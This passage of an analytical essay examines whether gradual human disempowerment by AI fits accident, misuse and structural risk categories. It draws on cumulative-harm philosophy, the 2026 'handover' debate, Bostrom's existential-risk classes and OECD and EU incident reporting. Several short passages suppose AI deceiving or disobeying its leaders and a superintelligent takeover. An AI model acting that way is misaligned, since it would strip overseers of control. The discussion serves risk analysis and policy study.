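If Jedlička is right, the history of the period would include clashes with known dates and participants. A government might use AI surveillance to break a strike, which would be misuse. Saboteurs might corrupt a model's training data so that it gave dangerous advice. This would be partly misuse and partly accident, since the saboteurs would have intended it but the developer would not.

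Single decisions might also matter more than the structural account suggests. Jedlička gives the example of the Gauge Act of 1846, which settled a conflict between British railway companies over the width of their tracks. Such a choice is expensive to reverse once an industry has built around it. If one law could set the direction of AI for decades, whoever passed or blocked it might have prevented much of the loss. Whether a single agent could have prevented the loss would then have a different answer at that moment than in an ordinary year.

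Incentives would still help determine who took which side. In the purchasing industry, the firms and customers that gained from AI would defend it, and the people who used to work as buyers would oppose it. A different leader or strike might change when they clashed without changing who was on each side.

Jedlička's evidence shows that people often resist new technology, but not that they usually succeed. He offers his historical comparisons as aids to thought and gives no probabilities. He accepts that some futures may end in disempowerment, and that events could follow the gradual account for a long time before unrest broke out. He also accepts that a government that suppressed a revolt might strengthen the existing order for decades. As he acknowledges, Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolt, but they expect AI-equipped security forces to contain it.

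Resistance also requires people to notice a loss and mind it. Jedlička draws on reactance theory, which predicts that people push back when they feel someone is threatening a freedom they value. Few customers would feel that cheaper goods threaten their freedom. He also recognises that people who grow attached to AI companions may defend them instead. His critique makes a smooth, worldwide loss of influence less plausible, but it does less to weaken the idea that people could lose influence unevenly, after resisting.

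### Without the villains and the faults

A loss with mixed causes would not count as structural if it required misuse or failing AI. In the purchasing industry, the loss can happen without either, because 95 firms still delegate for profit when there is no lobbyist and the software works perfectly. If a $200,000 tax removes that gain, they keep their human buyers, even if the software company wants to sell to them. Lobbying can protect the incentive to delegate, but firms would not delegate without that incentive.

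The presence of bad actors shows only that the categories overlap, as they did in the Uber crash, an accident with structural causes. Some classifications allow for this by giving one risk several labels. But the purchasing example deliberately excludes malice and faulty AI, and whether a real economy would stay free of them probably depends on how much influence people lose.

Competition and ordinary self-interest could be enough to take away most people's influence over employers, suppliers and governments. Even *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which doubts much of the scenario, accepts that risk. It is much harder to explain how presidents and the heads of AI companies would also lose control, unless their AI deceived or disobeyed them. Disempowerment of everyone, including these leaders, would therefore probably involve an accident.

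If those leaders did not lose their own influence, "structural" would describe how they came to hold so much power, but perhaps not why they kept it. If they were few enough to agree among themselves, they could give other people their influence back, so refusing would be a decision made by people who were easy to identify.

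## How harmless choices can add up to a harm

Unlike such leaders, none of the 95 purchasing firms could return more than one percentage point of the industry's decisions to people. Together, the firms may cause a cumulative harm, one that arises from many small contributions, none of which is noticeably harmful alone. Economists and philosophers have argued about cumulative harm for decades, mostly using examples from travel, shopping, fishing and pollution. They disagree about whether the contributors do anything wrong, and the answer affects how to classify such cases in a scheme that sorts harms by the person or machine at fault.

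### Choices that nobody adds up

Ithaca, a town in upstate New York, once had passenger trains that ran in almost any weather. Most residents drove, flew or took the bus, and wanted the train mainly in bad weather. That wasn't enough business, so the service ended. The economist Alfred Kahn, who taught at the town's university, used the case to illustrate a general problem in *The tyranny of small decisions* (1966). He argued that travellers had only ever chosen how to make one journey at a time, and that nobody had asked them whether they wanted to keep a railway for emergencies, though they might have been willing to pay for one.

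In the same way, 100 consumers may each choose an option and together produce a result that the same 100 people would have voted against. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) quotes Kahn as writing that consumers can lose out because each decision they face is so narrow. Businesses make larger decisions than their customers do, because each business anticipates what many customers will do over time.

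Customers of the purchasing firms face the same narrow choice. If the industry has a million customers, each delegation saves the average customer 20 cents a year. Customers who pick the cheapest product are choosing only between products, and no one asks them whether they would give up 95% of the industry's human decisions to save $19 a year each. They might say yes, but their purchases are poor evidence of whether they would.

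The travellers in Kahn's example were also the people who lost the trains. Nobody wronged them and no machine failed, so an investigator looking for fault would have found none.

### The harmless torturers

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) imagined a thousand torturers with a thousand victims. At first, each torturer turns a switch a thousand times on one victim's machine. The victim can't feel the difference between one turn and the next, but a thousand turns cause severe pain. Then the torturers change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on every machine. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

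Parfit thought it absurd to conclude that the torturers had stopped doing wrong. He blamed the mistake on the assumption that only an act's own effects can make it wrong. In a simpler case, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway, but together they killed him. Parfit concluded that an act that harms nobody may be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

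His principle for the torturers also depends on what each one knows. A torturer acts wrongly if he knows that people will suffer when enough torturers press the button, and believes that enough will. By this standard the first purchasing firm did nothing wrong, because its manager had no reason to expect 94 others to follow. The fiftieth manager, however, could see that the industry was moving toward delegation. A scheme based on fault would therefore classify identical acts differently, placing the early delegations closer to accidents and the late ones closer to misuse, in the wide sense of unethical use.

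But the torturers produce only pain, while the firms also produce cheaper goods, so Parfit's example of fishermen on a lake is a closer match. Each fisherman can catch more by ignoring limits, and this only slightly reduces what each of the others catches. They all believe that such trivial effects don't matter morally, so they all ignore the limits without doing anything they think is wrong, and after a few seasons they can't feed their children.

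Unlike the fishermen, the purchasing firms would not gain by agreeing on limits. The public loses influence but also gets lower prices. Under Parfit's principle, the firms act wrongly only if the outcome is worse overall, so someone must first decide how much the lost influence was worth.

### Whether one switch must have done it

Shelly Kagan, another philosopher, thinks people misdescribe these cases. In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), he argued that when many acts together cause a harm, some of them must trigger it. His main example is a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. Most purchases don't affect the order, but every 25th leads the butcher to order another crate.

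A shopper who doesn't know how many chickens have been sold has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more to suffer, an average of one chicken per purchase. Kagan is defending consequentialism, the view that an act's results determine whether it is right. He says a consequentialist can condemn the purchase as a bad risk if a chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating it.

The purchasing industry would work like this if people's bargaining power had a threshold. Suppose suppliers listen to people only while people make the purchasing decisions at 30 or more of the 100 firms. After 70 firms have delegated these decisions to AI, suppliers still listen. When the 71st firm delegates, only 29 are left, and people lose all their bargaining power at once.

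A manager who doesn't know how many of the other 99 firms will delegate might treat every number from 0 to 99 as equally likely. The chance that exactly 70 of them will delegate is then 1 in 100. In return for this risk, each delegation saves customers $200,000 a year. It leaves the firms' combined profits unchanged, since one firm gains $198,000 and the other 99 lose $2,000 each. If these are the only other effects, delegating is a bad risk for society whenever people's bargaining power is worth more than $20 million a year.

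Kagan warns that the order of the acts is usually irrelevant, which is a reason not to single out the 71st firm for blame. If exactly 71 firms delegate, any one of them, even the first, could have preserved people's bargaining power by holding back. If 95 delegate, no single firm could have done so, because the other 94 would still have been more than enough.

Managers in this industry also know more than Kagan's shopper does. Each firm gains $198,000 by delegating whatever the others do, so a manager can predict that nearly all of them will delegate. If the manager is 99% sure that the final number will be far above 71, and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over the hundred possibilities, the chance that their own choice makes the difference falls to 1 in 10,000. Delegating would then be a bad risk only if people's bargaining power were worth more than about $2 billion a year.

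Kagan accepts this kind of result. If a shopper knew for certain that exactly 66 other people would buy chickens that day, a 67th purchase would change nothing, and Kagan sees no consequentialist objection to it unless it encourages other people to eat chicken. This is awkward in the case of the purchasing industry, because when competition is stronger, each manager can be surer that the others will delegate, which weakens the case against any one manager delegating.

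In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Budolfson (2018) argues that the appeal to expected consequences fails more widely. Real supply chains contain waste and slack that can absorb a single purchase, so shoppers may have good reason to think their own effect is far below the average. The 24 delegations beyond the 71st are slack of this kind.

Parfit meant his appeal to groups to cover such cases, but it is hard to say who belongs to the group. He defined it as the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. Any 25 of the 95 firms could have done so, so the definition doesn't identify a single group. Parfit recognised a similar difficulty in a rescue where five people do a job that needs only four. He suggested asking what each person had reason to believe at the time.

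In an unfinished draft, *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) abandoned his earlier appeal to groups and argued that the effects of single acts explain these cases more simply. But he still thought that people could act wrongly together while each of them acted rightly. This can happen when they would achieve a better outcome if they all acted differently, but anyone who did so alone would make things worse.

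If one purchasing firm returns to human buyers on its own, it costs customers $200,000 a year and restores no bargaining power. If 25 firms return together, they restore all of it, at a total cost of $5 million a year. Parfit held that only individuals can deserve blame, so if each firm is blameless, the group is too. The firms may therefore have caused a serious loss that they could have avoided together, even if an investigator correctly finds that none of them is to blame.

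### When influence fades without a threshold

Bargaining power might instead fall steadily, by one percentage point with each delegation. No firm would then trigger a sudden loss, but each would cause a small one that people probably wouldn't notice. Kagan doubts that a pain can get worse without feeling worse, though he allows that people could lose goods without noticing if well-being includes more than experience. Influence seems to be such a good, since a voter loses a little of it, without feeling the loss, whenever someone else joins the electoral roll.

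In this version each firm is responsible for its own percentage point, however many others delegate. A manager may still find the harm hard to take seriously. In a draft, Parfit suggests imagining the same total effect concentrated on fewer people. Suppose 100 towns rely on human buyers to press suppliers to keep the towns' rivers clean, and each firm that delegates takes 1% of this leverage from every town. A manager might hesitate if the firm instead took all the leverage from a single town. Parfit thought that spreading out the effects makes no moral difference when the total is the same.

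The harm from losing influence may not be proportional to the influence lost. A town can probably still get its river cleaned after losing 1% of its leverage, but not after losing all of it. Parfit says that when the effect of one more act differs from the average effect, we should count the effect of that one act. The first few delegations might then do almost no harm and the later ones a great deal, even without a sharp threshold.

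In practice, the point at which people lose their bargaining power is likely to be vague. They clearly have it when they make all the decisions and have very little when they make 5%, but nobody could name the delegation that ended it. Kagan argues that pain has no vague cases of this kind. The victim says that nothing hurts before anyone turns a switch, and that it hurts terribly after a thousand turns. The answer must change somewhere in between, even if only from a confident "no" to a hesitant one, so at least one turn must have changed how the victim felt.

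Kagan's proof relies on people's immediate reports of their own experience, but people don't directly experience bargaining power. They might keep saying they were in charge long after suppliers had stopped listening to them. The proof therefore doesn't show that some single act of delegation must have ended people's influence.

Julia Nefsky, who introduces the wider puzzle in *The Problem of Collective Impact* (2016), also rejects Kagan's solution. In her reply to him, she raised the worry that there may be no precise fact about which outcomes are harmful. If so, there may be no single contribution that turns a harmless outcome into a harmful one, and nobody can calculate the chance that theirs will. Nye, writing about environmental damage, argues that an approach based on expected consequences can still be used despite this imprecision.

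The blog post *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) answers Nefsky more bluntly, arguing that the expected effect is much the same whether many contributions each make a very small difference or a few trigger large changes. That seems right for anything that comes in degrees, such as a share of purchasing decisions. Nefsky's worry has more force for all-or-nothing claims. Gradual disempowerment is supposed to become irreversible eventually, but there may be no particular date on which it does.

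In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, Nefsky also offers a different account of why a contribution can matter. She considers everyday choices where no single one seems likely to affect the result. On her view, an act can help to bring about an outcome even if the outcome would have happened anyway. Roughly, the act helps if the outcome is still open and could fail to happen because too few people act that way.

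When 20 purchasing firms have delegated their buying to AI, a firm that keeps its human buyers can help preserve people's influence, even if its choice turns out not to be decisive. Once 95 have delegated and none will go back, keeping human buyers no longer helps. A firm therefore has the strongest moral reason to keep them while the loss of influence is still hard to see.

### Responsibility among many people

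In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this kind of difficulty in government the "problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. Thompson would hold officials personally responsible if they contributed to the result and weren't acting under compulsion or excusable ignorance. He was sceptical of the excuse that someone else would have done the same. He didn't want to blame only the person at the top, who may have known little, or to blame the whole organisation, which can excuse every individual in it.

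A purchasing manager would offer the same excuse. But Thompson's officials work in one organisation, with job descriptions, records and superiors who can ask questions. The 95 firms have no common superior, and each firm's records show only its own decisions. In later work Thompson proposed making particular people responsible for the design of an organisation's procedures, so that someone answers for flaws that no single decision reveals. A government could do something similar by requiring an official to report each year how many purchasing decisions people still make across the industry. An official who failed to report would be identifiably at fault, as no one is now.

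Iris Marion Young, another political theorist, separated responsibility from fault altogether. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) she describes Sandy, a single mother who must leave her flat because a developer has bought the building. Sandy can't find anything affordable near her job, so she spends her savings on a car to commute from further away. She then can't pay the deposit on the flat she finds there, and faces homelessness. Everyone she deals with follows the rules and treats her decently.

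Young called Sandy's situation a structural injustice. This arises when ordinary social processes put some people at risk of domination or deprivation while widening other people's opportunities. Looking for a culprit is useful when someone has broken a rule, but nobody has in Sandy's case. Young argued that everyone whose actions contribute to such a process shares a responsibility to work with others to change it. This responsibility is forward-looking and doesn't imply blame. How much each person should do depends on their power over the process, how much they gain from it, their interest in changing it and their ability to organise.

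In the purchasing industry, under Young's account, most of the responsibility would fall on the software company and the larger customers, which have power, and on the delegating firms, which gain. The towns on polluted rivers would also have some responsibility, because they have the strongest interest in change. A government can learn from the "structural" heading in the three-way scheme that it should look at incentives, but not who should start. Young's account helps with that even when nobody is at fault.

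The philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected in the book's foreword that Young excuses people too easily. If people have a responsibility to act but don't, they seem to deserve blame once the chance has passed. This is a good objection. Suppose a trade association invites all 95 firms to discuss returning to human buyers together, and most of them don't come. Nobody was to blame for the loss at first, but the firms that stayed away may now be to blame for its continuing. Someone classifying the harm would reach a different answer after the meeting than before it.

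### Whether comfortable people have lost anything

All of this assumes that losing influence is a harm. That is easiest to doubt in relative disempowerment, where people lose their share of influence but stay well off. If well-being consists only of pleasant experience, as hedonists believe, then people who feel fine have lost nothing that matters in itself. If it consists of getting what one wants, they have lost something only as long as they want influence, and a culture shaped by AI might lead them to stop wanting it. People who think governing oneself is part of a good life would count the loss as a harm even if nobody minded.

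Whether the choices add up to a harm also depends on what the outcome is compared with. Parfit measured harm against what would have happened if people had acted differently. If AI made everyone ten times richer, most people would probably be better off than in a world without AI. But the alternative might be a world almost as rich, where firms used AI under rules that people could still change. Compared with that world, people might have given up their influence for little extra wealth.

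Even a hedonist could accept another reason for concern, which is that comfortable people without influence would depend on the goodwill of whoever, or whatever, had replaced them. If that goodwill had a 1% chance of ending each year, the chance that people were still well off would be about 61% after 50 years and 37% after 100. The philosopher Philip Pettit goes further and argues that people are unfree whenever someone else has this kind of unchecked power over them, even if that person never uses it.

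If losing influence isn't a harm in itself, an accident-and-misuse scheme isn't incomplete for leaving it out. The scheme would still have to cover harms that might follow from the loss, such as a ruler who stopped feeding people he no longer needed.

### Agreeing to each step

People might also have agreed to the loss. A customer who buys the cheaper product hasn't agreed to much, because the firm has already delegated and the customer can only choose what to pay. To consent, customers would need some control over the delegations. Suppose the million customers own all 100 firms and vote on each delegation in turn, knowing how much influence they have left. They could stop whenever they thought the next percentage point of influence was worth more than 20 cents to each of them. If they never stopped, it would be natural to say that they had accepted the total loss.

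In 1990 the philosopher Warren Quinn described a man who wears a device that can pass an electric current through his body. Each week he can raise the current by one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never lower it. Each increase is too small for him to feel, so each step looks worth taking. Eventually he is in such pain that he would gladly return all the money to go back to the start.

The man in Quinn's example knew the facts, had full control and agreed to each step, yet he would have rejected the combined result. The customers could make the same mistake if each percentage point seemed negligible when they voted on it and they couldn't buy back their influence later. Their consent would show that the firms hadn't wronged them, but not that they were unharmed. Neither of the fault-based headings, accident and misuse, describes what happened to them, because the software worked as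 they wanted and nobody took advantage of them.

### Handing over on purpose

Some people in the AI industry think humanity should deliberately hand over certain decisions to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported on 25 November that this was a common view inside Anthropic. Its supporters compare this to using self-driving cars. They argue that people should drive much less once the evidence shows that AI drives more safely. Similarly, they argue that once AI can cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to hand over control could be irrational or even unethical.

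Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said he wanted people to have agency over the future, though neither man named Anthropic.

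Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, according to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and compared the issue to old arguments about autocracy, in which faster decisions would not justify giving up self-determination. Axios stood by its report.

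In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the denial consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements. But in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) thought it was reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and other Anthropic leaders' remarks.

Amodei also said that the report had confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a particular task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. This distinction is clear for any single task, but the purchasing firms only ever let AI complete tasks, and people still lost control of 95% of the industry's decisions. Mowshowitz observes that people already let AI make some decisions, including when it writes code for them. The executives probably agree about many individual tasks, but how much to delegate in total remains unsettled. Kahn thought a series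 of small choices could leave that total unexamined.

OpenAI's proposal *People must remain in control of the future*, published five days after the Axios report, addresses the combined effect of these choices by calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Mowshowitz doubts that any current plan for keeping control would be stable, except not building superintelligent AI at all.

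Many people can expect a handover to AI without consenting to one. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, despises the industry's expectation that AI will take over from people, which he calls "the silent consensus". "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable," he said in a Harvard lecture, reported in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). He added that people who held this view five or ten years ago would have expected far more disempowerment by now than has occurred.

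Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes someone at a large AI company who described permanent rule by a hopefully benevolent AI as "not my preferred outcome" but saw no other option. This person reasons much like a purchasing manager who is sure the other firms will delegate. If enough people in the industry think this way, their belief that nobody can stop the handover could help bring it about, even if most of them would vote against it.

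If 60% of a country's voters chose in a free and informed referendum to let AI run the government, and they could later take the power back, it would be hard to call the decision a harm. It would resemble letting an independent central bank set interest rates. But voters would need to understand enough to know when to reverse it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 5 to 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science.

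If a 60% majority gave up self-government and couldn't take it back, the other 40% and everyone born later would lose their influence without having agreed. John Stuart Mill argued that freedom does not include the freedom to sell oneself into slavery, and a majority has an even weaker claim to give away other people's self-government.

Such a vote is hard to classify under the scheme, even if the result is a harm. It isn't an accident, because the voters got what they intended. They meant well, so it is misuse only if giving away other people's influence counts as unethical use of AI. Whether it is structural depends on whether the agent is the country or the individual voter. The country could have prevented the loss by voting no, but no single voter could have changed a result of 60 to 40.

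## Whether the scheme sees only events

A referendum that handed government to AI would at least have a date. The purchasing industry's loss has none, because 95 firms delegated one at a time and nothing went wrong on any particular day. A critic could argue that people who look for accidents and attacks will overlook such a loss, even with a structural heading to put it under. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

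1. Accident and misuse each need a moment when something goes wrong.
2. The best-known structural examples also end in an event, such as a war or a crash.
3. Gradual disempowerment need not contain any such moment.
4. Therefore people who rely on the three-way scheme will miss it.

### Faults that last for years

The usual examples of accident and misuse happen at a particular moment, when a car hits someone or a drone explodes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought analysts focused too much on the final step leading to a harm, but a loss that builds up over decades may have no such step.

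But the definitions of accident and misuse don't require a single event. They require a fault, either in a system or in someone's conduct, and a fault can persist. An AI system can behave in unintended ways every day for years, as the health-care model did when it underestimated how ill Black patients were. A government can use AI to spy on its critics for a generation.

Suppose all 95 purchasing firms had delegated on the same afternoon. That would have been a clear event, but "accident" and "misuse" would fit no better than before, because the software would still have worked and the managers would still have wanted only to save money. Without a fault, the firms fall outside both categories, however fast or slowly they act.

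### Structural harms without a war or a crash

The critic is partly right about the structural examples. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give far more space to wars and the Uber crash than to monopolies, labour displacement and the erosion of privacy, which share a single sentence. But all three of those harms can develop gradually. For example, a market can become a monopoly over 20 years as one rival after another closes.

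Writers may prefer events because events make better stories. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that people overrate dangers that resemble films and novels, which he called "good-story bias". But his example of a neglected danger was a sudden event in which humanity dies out without warning and nothing replaces it. So the bias may favour heroes and villains more than events, and gradual disempowerment could lack all three.

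Sorting some of the earlier examples by cause and by timing shows that the two are independent:

| Cause | The harm comes in an event | The harm builds up |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | The fatal Uber crash | A health-care model that keeps underestimating illness |
| Misuse | A drone attack | A government's long surveillance of its critics |
| Structure | A nuclear war between states that fear for their forces | Labour displacement |

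The scheme can classify every example in the table, but only by cause. An official who hears that a risk is "structural" doesn't learn whether to expect a crisis or a slow decline.

### The comparison with climate change

Climate change, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe also mention, is the best evidence that people can recognise a slow harm with no culprit. The philosopher Toby Ord has contrasted nuclear weapons, which a few powerful actors control, with climate change, which he described as "the aggregation of small effects from the choices of everyone in the world". Governments signed a climate treaty in 1992 without waiting for one decisive disaster.

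A loss of human influence is harder to notice than climate change, for two reasons. Scientists have measured carbon dioxide in the air continuously since 1958, when it stood at about 315 parts per million, and it has since passed 420. Nobody has a comparable record of how much influence people have. Climate change also causes heatwaves and floods, which have dates and victims and appear in the news. Relative disempowerment might come with rapid economic growth, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that the apparent prosperity could hide the shift in economic power.

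Climate change shows that the structural category can include slow harms, but it is weaker evidence that anyone would place gradual disempowerment there in time.

### Whether there would really be no moment

Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss that can happen without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or a coordinated bid for power. It still involves events, since each of the 95 delegations has a date and probably a signed contract. If people's bargaining power collapses at the 71st, that delegation is the decisive moment, though nobody in the industry would recognise it at the time.

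Jedlička, who expects open conflict over AI, thinks that gradual scenarios rely too much on general trends and too little on unique events, such as a catastrophe that permanently changes a society's direction. His criticism is a reason to look for more visible moments.

But the critic's premise is only that a decisive moment isn't necessary. A failed strike could happen during the loss without causing it. In absolute disempowerment, people would notice when they couldn't afford food, but by then they would have already lost the power to do much about it.

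The premise about gradual disempowerment therefore holds, but the other two are false as general claims. A government that used only "accident" and "misuse" would miss the purchasing industry's loss because it would be looking for a fault. Adding "structure" would give it a category that fits the loss, though the standard examples of that category might lead it to watch for a war.

### Bostrom's whimpers

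Bostrom's 2002 classification gives slow disasters a category of their own. It covers existential risks, which he defines as threats that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. He divides them into four classes:

- **Bangs:** intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, caused by an accident or by deliberate destruction.
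- **Crunches:** human life continues, but humanity can never develop into "posthumanity", a stage with far greater capacities than people have today.
- **Shrieks:** some form of posthumanity arises, but it achieves only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable.
- **Whimpers:** a posthuman civilisation arises, then gradually and irreversibly loses almost everything people value.

Bostrom defined a bang as a sudden disaster caused by accident or deliberate destruction, but his definition of a whimper mentions neither cause. This gives some support to the critic, who also connects accident and malice with sudden disasters.

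Bostrom's main example of a whimper closely resembles gradual disempowerment. Machine minds could copy themselves almost instantly, so they would evolve much faster than people do. The activities that people value might not be the most productive ones. Bostrom calls anyone who spends some resources on less productive activities a "hobbyist", and he expects hobbyists to fall behind competitors who spend nothing on such activities.

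Suppose hobbyists and their competitors start with equal wealth, which grows by 2% a year for the hobbyists and 3% for their competitors. After 100 years the hobbyists are about seven times richer, but their share of all wealth has dropped from 50% to 27%. After 500 years they are about 20,000 times richer and own less than 1% of the total.

Bostrom calls this being outcompeted in a relative sense. In the absolute sense, the hobbyists lose possessions until they die out. He thought they could avoid the absolute decline if property rights were almost perfectly secure, and that even the relative decline could count as a whimper if enough potential was lost. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment in much the same way.

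Bostrom's remedy was a tax on the non-hobbyists, similar to the $200,000 tax that would protect human buyers. But societies without the tax would outgrow those with it, so he thought it might work only under a "singleton", a single highest authority such as a democratic world government.

Gradual disempowerment still doesn't fit neatly into Bostrom's category of whimpers. A whimper begins after a posthuman civilisation has arisen, whereas people could lose their influence in an economy much like today's. If they then stayed comfortable but could never develop further, the outcome would be closer to a crunch. Bostrom defines crunches and shrieks by where humanity ends up, so only the definitions of bangs and whimpers involve speed.

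Even a slow disaster may have an important moment at its beginning. Bostrom warned that competition of this kind could be difficult or impossible to stop once it was under way, so near-term choices might settle the outcome long before it arrived. A ban on AI purchasing would also have to come early.

### Slow damage that ends in a collapse

Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, makes timing the main distinction. The decisive hypothesis is that AI causes an existential catastrophe through an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. She attributes this view to much of the earlier literature, including Ord, who took a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event". The accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

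Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and political resistance has kept a basic income from making up for the loss. Deepfakes have made public debate almost impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, and criminals break into household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments are too distrusted and too busy with problems at home to coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

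A healthier society might have survived the same attack. Kasirzadeh's explanation therefore resembles the avalanche comparison, with years of damage steepening the slope and the cyberattack setting off the slide. She shifts the emphasis from the trigger to what came before it, but the catastrophe is still an event.

Gradual disempowerment could be complete without the cyberattack. If the grids had kept working, the people in her story would still have lost most of their jobs and much of their political freedom. The catastrophe would not yet have happened by her formal definition, but it might have by Kulveit and colleagues' account, if people could no longer recover what they had lost.

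The two accounts also differ in what accumulates. Most of Kasirzadeh's disruptions are harmful in themselves, and several are plainly misuse, such as the break-ins and the use of AI to design pathogens. An investigator could find a culprit for many of them. By contrast, when the purchasing firms delegate, their customers save money, and the shared loss grows alongside the savings.

As a result, resilience may be a poor guide to how much influence people have. Suppose a flood closes the industry's largest supplier. Purchasing software might find replacements within minutes, while human buyers would have needed weeks. The industry would recover faster than before, and a regulator watching for fragility would see an improvement, even though people made only 5% of the decisions. Backup power stations could likewise prevent the collapse in Kasirzadeh's story without giving people back any influence.

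Her broader remarks are more compatible with a loss that has no trigger. She compares accumulative risk to rising greenhouse gases and says existential risks could come from a build-up of small "incidents or decisions" instead of sudden, dramatic events. Jedlička treats her scenario and Kulveit and colleagues' as examples of the same gradual approach, but the difference between them matters for a government deciding what to monitor.

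Kasirzadeh recommends a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole system. Governments have so far put much of their effort into incident reporting instead.

### What the OECD counts as an incident

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has written definitions for AI incidents that it hopes many countries will share. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of AI directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be to people's health, critical infrastructure, human rights, certain legal rights, property, communities or the environment.

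A slow transfer of decisions could fall within this definition, because "circumstance" covers more than sudden events and ordinary use of AI is enough, without any malfunction. Perset and Aranda add that harm to democratic processes can count as harm to communities, and that the harm from a serious incident can last a long time. They chose the phrase "series of events" partly because smaller incidents might add up to a serious one.

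That last provision helps less than it seems to, because it concerns an accumulation of smaller *incidents*, each of which must already have caused harm. A firm that delegates its purchasing and lowers its prices has probably not caused an incident. Someone would have to report the whole series of such decisions as one incident and persuade others that losing influence over suppliers harms a community.

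The OECD's "AI hazard" category may be easier to use. It covers events or circumstances that could plausibly lead to an incident. A town that relied on human buyers to keep its river clean could report the falling number of buyers as a hazard before the river was polluted.

The town could fill in most of the form. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists 29 items of information, seven of them compulsory. The town would have to give a title, a description, its own details, supporting material, the severity, the type of harm and AI's part in it. It could call AI a "contributing factor" and choose "public interest" as the type of harm. Other items let it name human autonomy as the principle at stake and say that several AI systems interacted. The date, the product and the company responsible are optional.

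But few people would think to fill in the form. When the framework appeared in March 2025, the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor drew its cases from news reports, and the OECD was planning to let the public submit others. A newspaper that would probably cover a fatal crash is unlikely to cover the 41st firm to change its purchasing software. The monitor therefore misses some cases that fit the OECD's definition.

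### What the European Union counts as a serious incident

The European Union's AI Act has a narrower definition. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a serious incident is an "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system that directly or indirectly causes one of four kinds of harm:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
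- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Harm to communities, the most useful item in the OECD's list for this purpose, is missing.

The Act does not define "incident" on its own. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets it as an unplanned deviation in how a system performs, such as a misclassification, a sharp drop in accuracy or unexpected behaviour. The purchasing software does none of these things, so its takeover of the industry's decisions would not count as an incident under this interpretation, whether it reached 95% of them in one day or over 30 years.

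A slow harm can pass the test if it results from a fault. One of the Commission's examples is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender, which could go on for years. So the European rule, like the categories of accident and misuse, depends more on whether there was a fault than on whether the harm happened at a particular moment.

The draft also has a test of causation that resembles the single-agent counterfactual. An incident causes a harm if, without the incident, the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened in the form it took. If each firm used a different company's software, removing one product would preserve only one percentage point of human decisions. If one company supplied all 95 firms, its product could pass the test, but there would still be no malfunction to report.

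Other parts of the Act come closer by requiring faster reporting of a "widespread infringement", which harms interests that many people share. The draft counts the functioning of democratic institutions among those interests. But an infringement must break EU law, and the firms' delegations are legal. Under the draft, an infringement must also qualify as a serious incident.

The Act also recognises "systemic risk" from the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can include negative effects on society as a whole. That definition requires no incident, and the developers of these models must assess and reduce such risks. Their duty to report events to the authorities, however, again concerns serious incidents.

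Article 73 places the reporting duty on providers of high-risk AI systems, which probably wouldn't include the makers of ordinary purchasing software. Even a company willing to report would have trouble with the deadlines. Providers normally have 15 days after becoming aware of a serious incident, and two days for a widespread infringement. A company selling to the whole industry would have to decide whether it became aware of the loss at the 30th delegation, the 71st or the 95th.

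### Repairing the reports or the scheme

These gaps are in the reporting systems, so they would remain under any classification of risks. An official who was certain that the purchasing industry's loss was structural would still have no European form for reporting it. Similarly, a new category for slow harms would produce no records unless someone collected the data.

The gaps may not be mistakes. The European Commission reads the rule on fundamental rights narrowly because authorities could otherwise receive many reports that need no action. If every delegation counted as an incident, the authorities would receive 95 reports of a lawful decision that lowered prices.

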